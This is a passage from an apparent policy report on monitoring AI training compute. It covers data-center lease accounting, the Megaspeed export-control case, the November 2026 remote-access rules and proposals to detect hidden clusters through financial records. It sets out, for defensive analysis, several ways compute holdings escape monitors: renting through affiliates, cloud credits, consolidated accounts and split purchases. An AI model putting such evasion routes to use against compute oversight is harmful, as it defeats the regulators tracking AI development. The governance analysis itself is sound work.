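| Sean, November 2026 | About $1.3 trillion | Not counted |

The August figures add up to about $1.38 trillion, or $1.44 trillion with another $68 billion of leases that Meta signed in July. The sum is slightly too low because the two columns use different measures. Companies report leases that have not started as a plain total of future payments, but they discount the leases on their balance sheets, so a payment counts for less the later it is due. At a 5% rate, $1 billion due in ten years counts as $614 million. Without discounting, the August total would be closer to $1.5 trillion.

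The claim was therefore about right for the summer of 2026, but it is now out of date. By November, leases that had not started came to $1.3 trillion, and adding August's $285 billion brings the total to almost $1.6 trillion. Meta's share has grown especially fast. InvestSkill's *META 10-K Deep Dive*, an AI-generated guide to the company's annual report, quotes $103.77 billion for the end of 2025. The quarterly report gives $182.88 billion three months later, and Murugaboopathy found $278.99 billion in August, excluding the July leases. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* cites a larger figure from Moody's, $2.8 trillion, which covers other commitments as well as leases.

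None of this is undeclared capacity in the sense that matters to a monitor. Murugaboopathy writes that the commitments "are not hidden", and rating agencies already use them. S&P, for example, included Oracle's $260 billion in its forecast of the company's debt. Most of the buildings are also unfinished or lack power. *The AI boom's missing balance-sheet question* (2026), a guest column in SiliconANGLE, separates the electrical load a project has requested from the load that is deliverable, connected and in use, and says each claim needs its own evidence. A signed lease is evidence of a plan, and its main use to a monitor is as an early warning, sometimes by several years, of where to look next.

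The dollar amounts also can't be converted into numbers of chips. Hyperion's $12.31 billion for four years is about $3.1 billion a year. If Meta had signed for 15 years at the same rent, the note would show about $46 billion for the same buildings. Oracle's leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, which makes its total look large next to Hyperion's. Amazon's total includes warehouses and aircraft. Oracle leases data centers to serve customers, so readers can't tell from its note which AI developer will use them.

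### Cloud credits, guarantees and a rival's chips

Outside companies can also support a developer without building anything for it. Often, a cloud company invests in a developer and pays partly in credits for using its own computers. Suppose it invests $5 billion, of which $4 billion is credits, and charges $2 for an hour of one chip. The credits buy two billion chip-hours, enough to run 100,000 chips for about two years and three months. The developer gets the use of a large cluster without owning the chips or paying cash to use them. A monitor could learn this from the cloud company's record of credits granted and spent, but not from an announcement of a "$5 billion investment". That record would be more useful than most financial records because it measures how much computing the developer uses.

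Nvidia has also supported cloud companies by guaranteeing some of their revenue, which makes it easier for them to borrow money for chips. Its reported commitments total $36 billion. If a cloud company needs $1 billion a year from a cluster to repay its lenders and customers pay only $700 million, a full guarantee would supply the other $300 million. The $36 billion is therefore the most Nvidia might pay, and a poor measure of how much compute the guarantees have helped to finance. Payments would also be lowest when the chips were busiest, so a monitor that tracked them would detect the least activity when the most compute was in use.

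Whether a guarantor gets to use the chips depends on the contract. Meta has a related obligation to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, which may shrink if the cloud company finds other customers. If it doesn't find them, Meta gets the capacity. The amount of compute available to Meta therefore depends partly on the cloud company's other sales, so nobody can know it in advance.

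Developers also rent computing capacity from each other. Anthropic, for example, rents from SpaceX, whose AI business competes with it. Counting chips by owner would overstate what SpaceX can use and understate what Anthropic can. If both companies declared the chips, a careless monitor would count them twice. SpaceX's records would help show which company uses the chips, and as a competitor, SpaceX has little obvious reason to understate Anthropic's use.

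Such rentals may not appear among a company's leases, so a monitor who searched only for leases could miss them. Under American rules, a contract is a lease only if it gives the customer control of identified equipment. Otherwise it is a service, and the company reports it with its other purchases. Meta's note lists $237.67 billion of these other commitments separately from its leases, mostly for cloud capacity, servers, networks and data centers.

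| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who can use them | Who bears losses if demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | Probably Meta | Meta | Meta, Blue Owl's funds, bondholders |
| Investment in credits | Cloud company | Developer, until the credits run out | Cloud company, as investor and supplier |
| Nvidia's guarantees | Usually the cloud company | The cloud company's customers | Nvidia up to its limit, then the cloud company and its lenders |
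| Renting from a rival | Rival developer | Tenant | Tenant during the contract, then the rival |

Moody's has warned of "circular" financing, in which chipmakers, technology companies and AI developers invest in, lend to and buy from one another, according to Reuters' *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*. The agency worries that these ties could make losses spread. They also complicate compute monitoring, because the same company may be a developer's shareholder, supplier and competitor, and only one of those roles may involve access to chips.

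### What is material to an investor

Accounting rules require companies to disclose material information, which is information that a reasonable investor would consider important. What counts as material depends on the size of the company. In the running example, the affiliate's 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion at $30,000 each. Meta had total assets of $366 billion at the end of 2025, according to InvestSkill's guide, so the purchase would equal 0.4% of its assets. Meta would have little reason to mention it separately, even though those chips could train a model above California's threshold in 90 days.

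Consolidation would help a little here. If the developer controls the affiliate, the developer's accounts must include the affiliate's assets and commitments. But these would be merged with the rest of the group's, and the accountants would remove any payments between the two companies. This gives investors the single figure they want for the whole group, but a monitor who suspects that the affiliate is running its own cluster needs the separate figures for each company, including those payments.

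Dean and Larsen want to move their compute accounts into companies' financial disclosures because misreporting there carries more liability, but the compute accounts would need a different rule about what to include. If the Hyperion venture bought the chips as well as the buildings, a compute report that followed Meta's consolidated accounts would lawfully omit the company's largest training cluster. A report based on who has the right to use the chips would include them regardless of who owned them, and would also cover credits and capacity rented from a rival.

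## Megaspeed and computing capacity leased abroad

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, has had far less public scrutiny than Meta, whose published accounts describe the campus it will rent and how long it has committed to stay. The details of Megaspeed's deals became public only when Reuters reviewed internal company records. Those records list billions of dollars in deposits from a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, for computing capacity in other countries.

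### How Megaspeed grew

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days and that the company became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

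Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, soon bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia chips for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Most of the chips came from the American arm of a Chinese company under US sanctions, according to 自由財經's *供應610億輝達晶片給中企白手套現蹤？*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times investigation. That arm is Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, which the US government blacklisted in 2023.

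Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, was a lender as well as a customer. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Apex lent money to Speedmatrix in 2024, with Speedmatrix's entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year. If it had defaulted, Apex might have had a claim on the chips.

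Nvidia says its own checks found that Megaspeed's owner is based outside China and that it has no Chinese shareholders. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* names the owner as a company called Swiftdata. A monitor looking for the beneficial owner would still have to find out who controls Swiftdata.

American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) cites a government statement that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month. The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days over reports linking him to Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang. Reuters could not verify reports that she had helped smuggle chips.

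### The $13.3 billion in contracts

On December 1, 2026, Reuters published its findings from 110 internal contract approvals dated 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries the main story; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars and equals US$13.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest entries, including these:

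| Other party | Entry | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Apex | Refundable deposit for 615 systems, March 2025 | 2.12 billion |
| Apex | 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, March 2025 | 1.52 billion |
| YTL DC South | 96 MW of Malaysian data center capacity for seven years, May 2025 | 897 million |
| Aivres | 249 computing modules with Blackwell chips, July 2025 | 804 million |
| Computility Technology | Proposed 100 MW facility, August 2025 | 781 million |
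| Aivres | 2,362 servers with H100 chips | 578 million |

The $13.3 billion total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals, so it doesn't measure Megaspeed's revenue or the value of its chips. One entry is a $445 million agreement to supply 2,248 computing modules, and another is a $547 million order from Aivres for 2,248 servers with H200 chips. Because the quantities match, the total appears to count the same machines twice, once when Megaspeed ordered them and once when it rented them out.

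Reuters' two stories also differ on the $1.52 billion, which AsiaOne's version calls an order and The Straits Times' version calls a refundable deposit. Both Apex entries come to about $3.45 million per system, so they probably record the same kind of payment. Both entries amend an agreement to supply computing power until March 2028.

Speedmatrix's July 2025 order works out to $3.2 million per module, or $3.8 million with components it ordered separately. If Apex's systems were similar, the deposits it paid as Megaspeed's customer would have covered most or all of the cost of the hardware, which Megaspeed would have owned.

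The number of chips depends on what Megaspeed meant by a "system". Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack contains 72 chips. A comparable ByteDance plan in Malaysia involved about 500 systems and 36,000 chips, which also implies 72 per system, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). At that rate, Apex's 1,055 systems would hold about 76,000 chips. If a Blackwell chip has the computing power of two and a half H100s, that is about 190,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

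A further $1.1 billion agreement adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity, due by February 28, 2026. A petaflop here means 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of one H100. The added capacity would therefore be close to that of the affiliate's 50,000 chips in the running example, or about half that if the contract figure is for less precise 8-bit operations.

All these figures describe agreements. Reuters could not establish which deals Megaspeed completed or whether anyone had obtained the necessary export licenses. The records do not show hardware reaching China. They also do not show who ultimately used the computing power or whether Chinese firms used it remotely.

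Neither Megaspeed nor Alibaba commented on the records. Megaspeed has previously denied wrongdoing and said that it complies with US export controls. Alibaba had earlier said that Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips. Nvidia said that it follows the government's lists of prohibited customers and is cooperating with congressional investigations. Nvidia was still checking Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

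### Owner, customer and funder in different countries

Leasing lets a company use chips in a country where it owns none. The table shows how many parties may be involved. It combines separate deals from Megaspeed's records, and these deals may not all cover the same chips.

| Role | Company | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware supplier | Aivres | United States |
| Buyer of the hardware | Speedmatrix, for Megaspeed | Malaysia, Singapore |
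| Data center landlord | YTL DC South and others | Malaysia |
| Customer and source of deposits | Apex | Singapore |
| Customer's parent | Alibaba | China |
| End user | Not identified | Unknown |

A registry that lists only owners would attribute none of these chips to China, even if site visits or location checks confirmed every entry. The monitor would learn about Apex only from the service agreement or the deposits, and about Alibaba only by finding out who owns Apex.

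The records include about $300 million of cloud agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian companies, an internal deal for 200 servers, and loans involving its Indonesian subsidiary. Consolidated accounts would leave out these internal transactions, although the transactions might connect a customer's contract in Singapore with machines in Malaysia.

The arrangement was not necessarily illegal. For most of this period, American rules largely barred the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but did not fully cover renting them abroad. They did restrict shipments of chips that someone else acquired on a Chinese company's behalf. The legality of a cluster could therefore depend on whether Megaspeed bought it for its own rental business or for a customer. A deposit covering the full price of the hardware is relevant but not conclusive, since a cautious cloud company might ask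 any large customer for money in advance.

### What inspections established

In September 2024, an official from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia after the size of the company's purchases aroused suspicion. *لغز Megaspeed* (محمد, 2025), an Arabic summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that Nvidia hardware was still in its original boxes. American officials worried that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

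The visit established that the hardware was in Malaysia that day. Boxed chips are not running, so nobody could have checked who was using them. They are also easier to move than installed chips. A second visit with a list of serial numbers could have shown whether the same chips were still there.

Nvidia inspected the data centers several times and told Bloomberg that it had accounted for all the chips on site, according to Thairath. This is useful evidence against smuggling, but Nvidia had sold the chips and had an interest in finding none missing. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* relays a conflicting finding by Bloomberg that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025, more than it appeared to have deployed. The gap could be explained by chips that had not yet been installed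 or by chips that had been moved elsewhere. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

According to the Taiwanese summary, The New York Times also checked sites in person, following Megaspeed's business records to a data center and shopping mall in Malaysia, a nearly empty office in Singapore and a run-down shop outside Kuala Lumpur. An empty office is weak evidence about a cloud company, because its machines are elsewhere.

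### A serial number in Shanghai

The best evidence of restricted chips in China came from loan documents. In November 2026, a company called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a Blackwell rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The lender's filing gave the rack's serial number. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found the rack's model and its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it. A second company had described a Blackwell server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

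Megaspeed presented the site to investors in 2024 as its largest data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*. But nobody has confirmed that Megaspeed had any part in bringing the rack to China. Shuoyao calls its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026).

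Lenders have their own reason to record exactly which machines they can seize, so loan papers can identify hardware that a service contract describes only as capacity. The loan papers helped here because someone borrowed against the equipment, and a buyer who paid cash would not have left such a filing.

The next table shows how long the public waited for each kind of evidence.

| Fact | Source | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
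|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed hardware in Malaysia | Physical inspection | September 2024 | October 2025 | 13 months |
| 136,000 chips imported | Customs records | 2023 to November 2025 | December 2025 | Weeks for the latest shipments, about two years for the earliest |
| Apex's two largest entries | Internal contracts | March 2025 | December 2026 | At least 20 months |
| Order for 249 Blackwell modules | Internal contracts | July 2025 | December 2026 | At least 16 months |
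| Blackwell server in Shanghai | Loan documents | Late 2025 | November 2026 | About a year |
| Blackwell rack in Shanghai | Loan filing | November 2026 | November 2026 | Less than a month |

Governments may have known some of this sooner, as American officials did in the first case. But anyone relying on published reports had to wait longer than a training run takes. If Megaspeed delivered the 44,820 petaflops on time, a customer could have completed three 90-day runs before Reuters reported the contract. At 40% of peak speed, each run could have used about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold.

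The July 2025 order also shows why the delay matters for enforcement. Speedmatrix recorded the order, with the server maker Aivres as the supplier, a month after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia's decision covered only its own sales, so a monitor would also have needed Aivres's order book.

### The Entity List

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix, Swiftdata and three other companies to its Entity List, citing the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorized users. Anyone supplying a listed company with goods under US export controls needs a license, which the department will normally refuse. A listing restricts trade and does not prove that a company committed a crime. Alibaba called Apex's inclusion "erroneous" and said it would challenge it.

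Analysts disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that it will hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and the department left out a designation that would have extended the listing to foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the presumption of refusal still has an effect. Either way, the listing restricts only new supplies and does not remove chips that Megaspeed has already installed or show who is using them.

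### The new rules on remote access

Until November 2026, BIS held that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the cloud company shipped nothing to the customer. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its authority. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department has now claimed much of that authority by regulation, which could give opponents grounds for a legal challenge.

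The new rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data center, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic,

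1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number. In 90 days at 40% of peak, 750 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for models. The rule therefore applies to much smaller amounts of computing than the laws on frontier developers do.

The rule also treats a Singapore subsidiary as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China, and it covers customers that train or supply models for such companies. A data center that later starts serving a restricted customer needs a license at that point, even for chips it already has. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says existing providers have 90 days to get a license, which puts the deadline at February 17, 2027.

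Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a license as well. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, but that these shipments require monthly reports. Suppliers must ask foreign data centers who their customers are and who owns those customers. If a data center won't answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

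Under these rules, Apex's agreements would probably need licenses if the capacity is in service and reaches the threshold. But the rules are meant to keep computing power from particular countries, not to measure how much each developer has. An American developer whose affiliate leased 50,000 chips in Malaysia would not need a license as a customer. The rules also don't combine the capacity that one company rents from several unconnected providers when applying the threshold.

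Malaysia may collect some of the missing figures itself. Its trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Officials could then compare the two, and a large gap might lead them to chips that were imported but not installed.

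## Proposals to use financial records to detect hidden compute

Bloomberg traced the Blackwell rack in Shanghai through a serial number in a loan filing, and Reuters learned of Alibaba's deposits with Megaspeed from internal contracts. Journalists found this evidence one case at a time. Several researchers have suggested that governments search financial records systematically, as they already do to catch money launderers.

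Financial records could be used to look for signs of an undeclared data center or to trace who pays for a known developer's chips. Most of the proposals concern hidden hardware, and all are brief sketches. None sets a threshold for reporting a payment, specifies which office would receive the reports, or estimates how many hidden sites the method would find. Apparently nobody has tried any of them. Rules on cloud customers and foreign investment are more developed, but governments wrote them to keep technology from particular countries.

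### How banks look for laundered money

Money launderers try to make criminal proceeds look like legitimate income. When a company opens an account, its bank has to confirm that the company exists and identify its business and beneficial owners. The bank then compares the company's payments with those it would expect from such a business. If a small furniture importer suddenly receives $40 million from three unrelated companies, the bank files a suspicious activity report. American banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

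Each bank sees only its own customers' side of a transaction. The three companies may use three different banks, none of which would find its own customer's payments strange. FinCEN can match reports from different banks, and it shares information with them through a partnership called FinCEN Exchange. An article in ACAMS Today, a magazine for people who work to prevent financial crime, suggested a central AI tool that many institutions would share.

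Wasil and colleagues cite a successful case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme. The authorities made several arrests and seized over $100 million.

The overall record of anti-money-laundering systems looks much worse. Eaton and Eber (2026), in *AI in AML*, write that current systems intercept less than 1% of an estimated $2 trillion laundered each year, while financial institutions spend about $206 billion a year on compliance. That is more than ten dollars for every dollar intercepted. The article argues for new software, so Eaton and Eber have a reason to stress the failures, and nobody knows the true total. *Using automation and AI to combat money laundering* (2024) reports estimates of between 2% and 5% of the world's GDP. The 1% figure also ignores criminals whom the checks deter. The figure does not carry over directly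 to AI, because a large data center, unlike laundered money, needs bulky deliveries to a fixed address. But it is a reason to doubt that investigators will notice a payment just because it is large.

### Payments that might point to a data center

*AML for AI as a verification mechanism* (AML stands for anti-money laundering), a short 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes applying the same approach to AI infrastructure. The system would track shell companies and their owners, along with purchases of chips, memory, racks, cooling equipment and generators. It would combine this information with shipping records, building permits, requests for grid connections, job advertisements and water use.

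The table sets out how each banking practice might carry over.

| Banking practice | Possible counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Chip sellers and cloud companies verify who is buying or renting | Resellers stand between the seller and the user |
| Find the beneficial owner | Investigators trace companies that buy equipment or lease sites | Some countries keep ownership secret |
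| Report suspicious transactions | Banks and suppliers report unusual orders for chips, electrical transformers, cooling or construction | Many ordinary businesses place similar orders |
| Match reports across institutions | An agency compares payments with customs records, permits and power requests | The records belong to different bodies in different countries |

Detecting hidden compute this way would depend mostly on matching financial records across companies. Suppose one company buys servers, another leases an old factory, and a third orders electrical transformers for 100 megawatts. Each transaction looks ordinary to the bank that handles it, but an agency that knew all three companies had the same owner would have good reason to look at the factory.

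The method in the post relies on open sources and would not use bank records, so despite its name it is more like Epoch AI's search for data centers than a bank's checks. Two of the databases it suggests list government tenders, where a private developer's orders would not normally appear. The author calls the idea "very raw" and says that the list of sources came from GPT. The closest thing to a test is a tool that some of the author's Ukrainian acquaintances built to search their government's procurement website in order to estimate the country's computing capacity, but the post gives no results.

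Wasil and colleagues suggest using bank data, including payments to known chipmakers. For customs, they cite Blue Lantern, a State Department program that checks American arms exports before licensing and after shipment. A similar program could verify that imported chips had arrived where the buyer said they would.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of financial intelligence as high and think it could be ready in less than a year. The only earlier work they list for it is a paper by Wasil and colleagues, which describes the method in a few sentences. Agencies already have the staff and legal powers, so the rating is plausible as a judgment about how soon they could start looking, but it is weak evidence of what they would find.

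Ownership checks also have to account for how easily people can form companies. Another article in ACAMS Today notes that EU countries must let founders set up at least private limited companies online, and that in Estonia this can take under two hours. A bank has no past transactions to compare with a new company's first large order.

### Forensic accounting and suppliers' records

Forensic accountants examine a company's books for signs of concealed transactions. Rahman recommends their work as one countermeasure to distributed training, but he does not rate it in his table of countermeasures. In an appendix, he argues that financial and procurement intelligence is "very well-suited" to finding a network of small sites, because the hardware costs so much.

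In his simulations, the hardware for a distributed run costs about $1.6 million at 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million at 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion at 10²⁶. He writes that purchases of around $441 million or more are "easily detectable" when private organizations make them in market economies. He compares the task to catching people who split cash deposits to stay below the amount American banks must report. Authorities would audit organizations they suspected of making undisclosed purchases.

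The comparison is apt, but it also shows why detection would be difficult. Because Rahman assumes that every site stays under the same chip limit, the hardware at each one costs less than $1 million whether the whole project costs $1.6 million or $3.8 billion. A bank that looked at each purchase separately could not tell the larger project from the smaller one. An agency would have to connect the purchases, and Rahman gives no evidence of how often anti-money-laundering staff manage this. The $1.6 million project would leave little to connect, since a university department might spend that much on computers.

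The longer a covert project runs, the more likely investigators are to notice it. If they have a 5% chance of noticing it in any month, independently of the other months, the chance that they notice it at least once is about 26% after six months and 71% after two years, by the same formula as for random samples. Rahman expects this growing risk to push cheats towards shorter runs. For the same amount of training, a shorter run needs more chips and therefore larger payments. A cheat could instead settle for less training, and Rahman finds that even six-month runs would exceed the legal thresholds by a wide margin.

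Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They count financial audits among 15 supplementary methods, meaning methods that cannot complete any of the paper's four subgoals or that a cheat could clearly get around. An auditor would check whether an organization's cash flows add up. Forged documents could defeat the audit, though forgery becomes riskier if employees have a safe way to report it. Baker and colleagues also propose simple plausibility checks. For example, if a major AI company said it had spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations, an inspector would ask why.

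They put information from data center suppliers in the same category. A supplier's order book can be more useful than a bank statement, because it may list the equipment, quantity and delivery address, while the statement shows only an amount and two names. Data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so a monitor could ask several unrelated suppliers about the same site. Anyone hiding a site would then have to deceive all of them or persuade them to keep quiet.

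### Pricing a 100 MW site

A monitor can also compare what a company says it has built with what it has spent. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a 100 MW site costs

0.1 gigawatts × $38 billion per gigawatt = $3.8 billion

Of this, about $2.6 billion pays for servers and networks and $1.2 billion for the building, power and cooling.

Rahman's prices give a higher figure for the hardware. He starts from $25,000 for an H100, multiplies by 1.64 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include the rest of the cluster:

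$25,000 × 1.64 × 1.23 = $50,430

At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 100 MW supplies about 77,000 H100s, which would cost $3.9 billion on this basis. That is about 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate, before adding the cost of the building. The choice of chip and any bulk discount could explain a difference this large, and an outsider would rarely know either.

Meta is a good test because it publishes detailed accounts. The hardware for a 100 MW site would be between 2.5% and 3.7% of the $106 billion of servers and network equipment in its March 2026 report. To notice that one such site was missing from a list of Meta's data centers, a monitor would have to price everything on the list to within a few percent. The two estimates above differ by about 50%, so the comparison can't work from published totals, though an auditor with Meta's invoices could price the hardware far more accurately.

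The method suits smaller companies. Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix had total assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024, less than either estimate of the hardware cost of a single 100 MW site. Equipping such a site would drastically change the accounts of a company that size.

In the running example, suppose the developer reports $7.5 billion of spending on data centers and declares 100,000 H100s, which need 130 MW. The monitor calculates

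unexplained spending = reported spending − estimated cost of declared sites

At Epoch AI's rates, the declared sites cost $4.9 billion, which leaves $2.6 billion unexplained, enough for some 50,000 more chips. With Rahman's hardware prices, the same sites cost $6.6 billion and only $0.9 billion is unexplained. The monitor would have reason to ask about the gap, but it couldn't tell whether the money had gone to a hidden cluster or an expensive supplier.

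Renting leaves a much smaller trace. If the affiliate pays $2 an hour for each of its 50,000 leased chips, a 90-day training run costs it

50,000 × 90 × 24 × $2 = $216 million

Buying and installing the same chips would cost about $2.5 billion at Rahman's prices. The rent is also an operating expense, so a monitor who counted only spending on buildings and equipment would miss it.

### Identifying cloud customers

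The cloud company that receives this rent is better placed than a bank to know what the rent pays for. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies verify their clients' identities, as banks do. The scheme would close gaps in export controls and could give officials early warning of sudden advances in AI.

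The Commerce Department adopted part of this idea in a rule it proposed on January 29, 2024. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, would have had to verify who their foreign customers were and keep records. According to DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*, providers would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity.

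Such a report would have linked a named customer to a particular training run, which bank records rarely do. But the rule covered only foreign customers, so if the affiliate in the running example were American, its cloud company would have had nothing to report.

The proposal appears to have stalled. It rested on a January 2021 executive order from President Trump and on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes the rule as not finalized, based on a March 2025 copy of the text.

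The remote-access rule of November 2026 partly serves the same purpose through chip suppliers. They can't avoid their duty to check a data center's customers by not asking, because "knowledge" under these rules includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day. Earlier in the supply chain, a January 2025 rule added a customer vetting form to the requirements for companies that manufacture and package advanced chips, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*.

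Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may have to find out about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask. Katten advises data centers to add up the compute they provide to each group of related customers across linked sites. A monitor looking for common control would want these totals, but would still have to combine them across several cloud companies.

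Katten also recommends that lenders check compliance with the export rules before they finance a data center, and write loan terms that treat a violation as a default. A bank that can demand repayment has considerable influence over a borrower and a reason to keep checking. But this is a law firm's advice, and a bank that follows it will look for Chinese customers, not a developer's total capacity.

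### What investors must report

The US Treasury's rules on outbound investment come closer than most to linking a funder with a model's training compute. They took effect on January 2, 2025, and cover American investments in certain companies with ties to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. As first issued, they require an investor to notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing a deal if the company develops an AI system trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. They prohibit the deal above 10²⁵ FLOP, or above 10²⁴ if the developer trained the system mainly on biological sequence data. Some military, surveillance and other uses trigger the rules regardless of compute.

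A notice describes the investor, the company, the value of the deal and the activity that makes it reportable. An official could therefore learn that an American fund had bought a stake in a Chinese developer with a model trained using more than 10²³ FLOP. The notice would not list the developer's chips.

The rules do not cover most of the ways outsiders pay for compute. They generally exempt purchases of publicly traded shares, and they cover ordinary loans only if the lender gains rights like a shareholder's. Buying chips or renting cloud capacity does not count as an investment. The rules also do not require disclosure of who invests in American developers. Apex's deposits with Megaspeed would have required no notice, because a Chinese group's subsidiary was paying a Singapore company. Congress voted in December 2025 to put a broader version of the program into law, but that version still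 addresses American money going to countries of concern.

### Controls on financing nuclear proliferation

Governments have more experience using financial controls against weapons programs. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every state to ban non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to ban others from financing such attempts. States must also control funds and services for exports that would contribute to proliferation. They report their own progress to a Council committee, which has no inspectors.

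The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Since 2012 its standards have also required countries to freeze the assets of people and companies that the Security Council lists in connection with proliferation. In 2020 FATF extended the standards to require governments and banks to assess the risk that someone will evade these sanctions.

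The case of Dandong Hongxiang, a Chinese trading company, shows what financial investigators can achieve. In September 2016 American prosecutors charged the company and four Chinese citizens with using front companies to make dollar payments for a North Korean bank under US sanctions. They also asked a court to confiscate money in 25 Chinese bank accounts. The payments passed through the American banking system, which gave the prosecutors evidence and jurisdiction. But according to the charges, the scheme ran from 2009 to 2015, far longer than any AI training run.

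The wider results of the proliferation sanctions are poor. The FATF reported in 2025 that only 16% of the countries assessed under its standards were applying them with high or substantial effectiveness. North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, so financial controls evidently did not stop its program.

Much of this system works by comparing names with a list, which helps only after somebody has identified the buyer. The US Entity List offers banks a similar list for AI chips, but Megaspeed had imported billions of dollars' worth of hardware before the Commerce Department added it to the list. Banks also may never see an invoice or shipping document when a buyer simply transfers money to a seller, so they might not know whether a $50 million payment to an electronics distributor is for AI servers or mobile phones.

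### Where the money trail ends

A monitor's prospects depend heavily on whether it already knows whom to investigate.

| Obstacle | Finding hidden hardware | Learning who funds a known developer |
|---|---|---|
| State budgets | A ministry can pay a domestic supplier through a state bank, with no foreign record | The state's support may be obvious even if the amount is secret |
| Barter and cloud credits | No payment reaches a bank | The developer's contracts should list the credits or exchanges |
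| Similar-looking purchases | A serious problem for transformers, cooling and construction | Matters little, because the monitor starts from the developer's own accounts |
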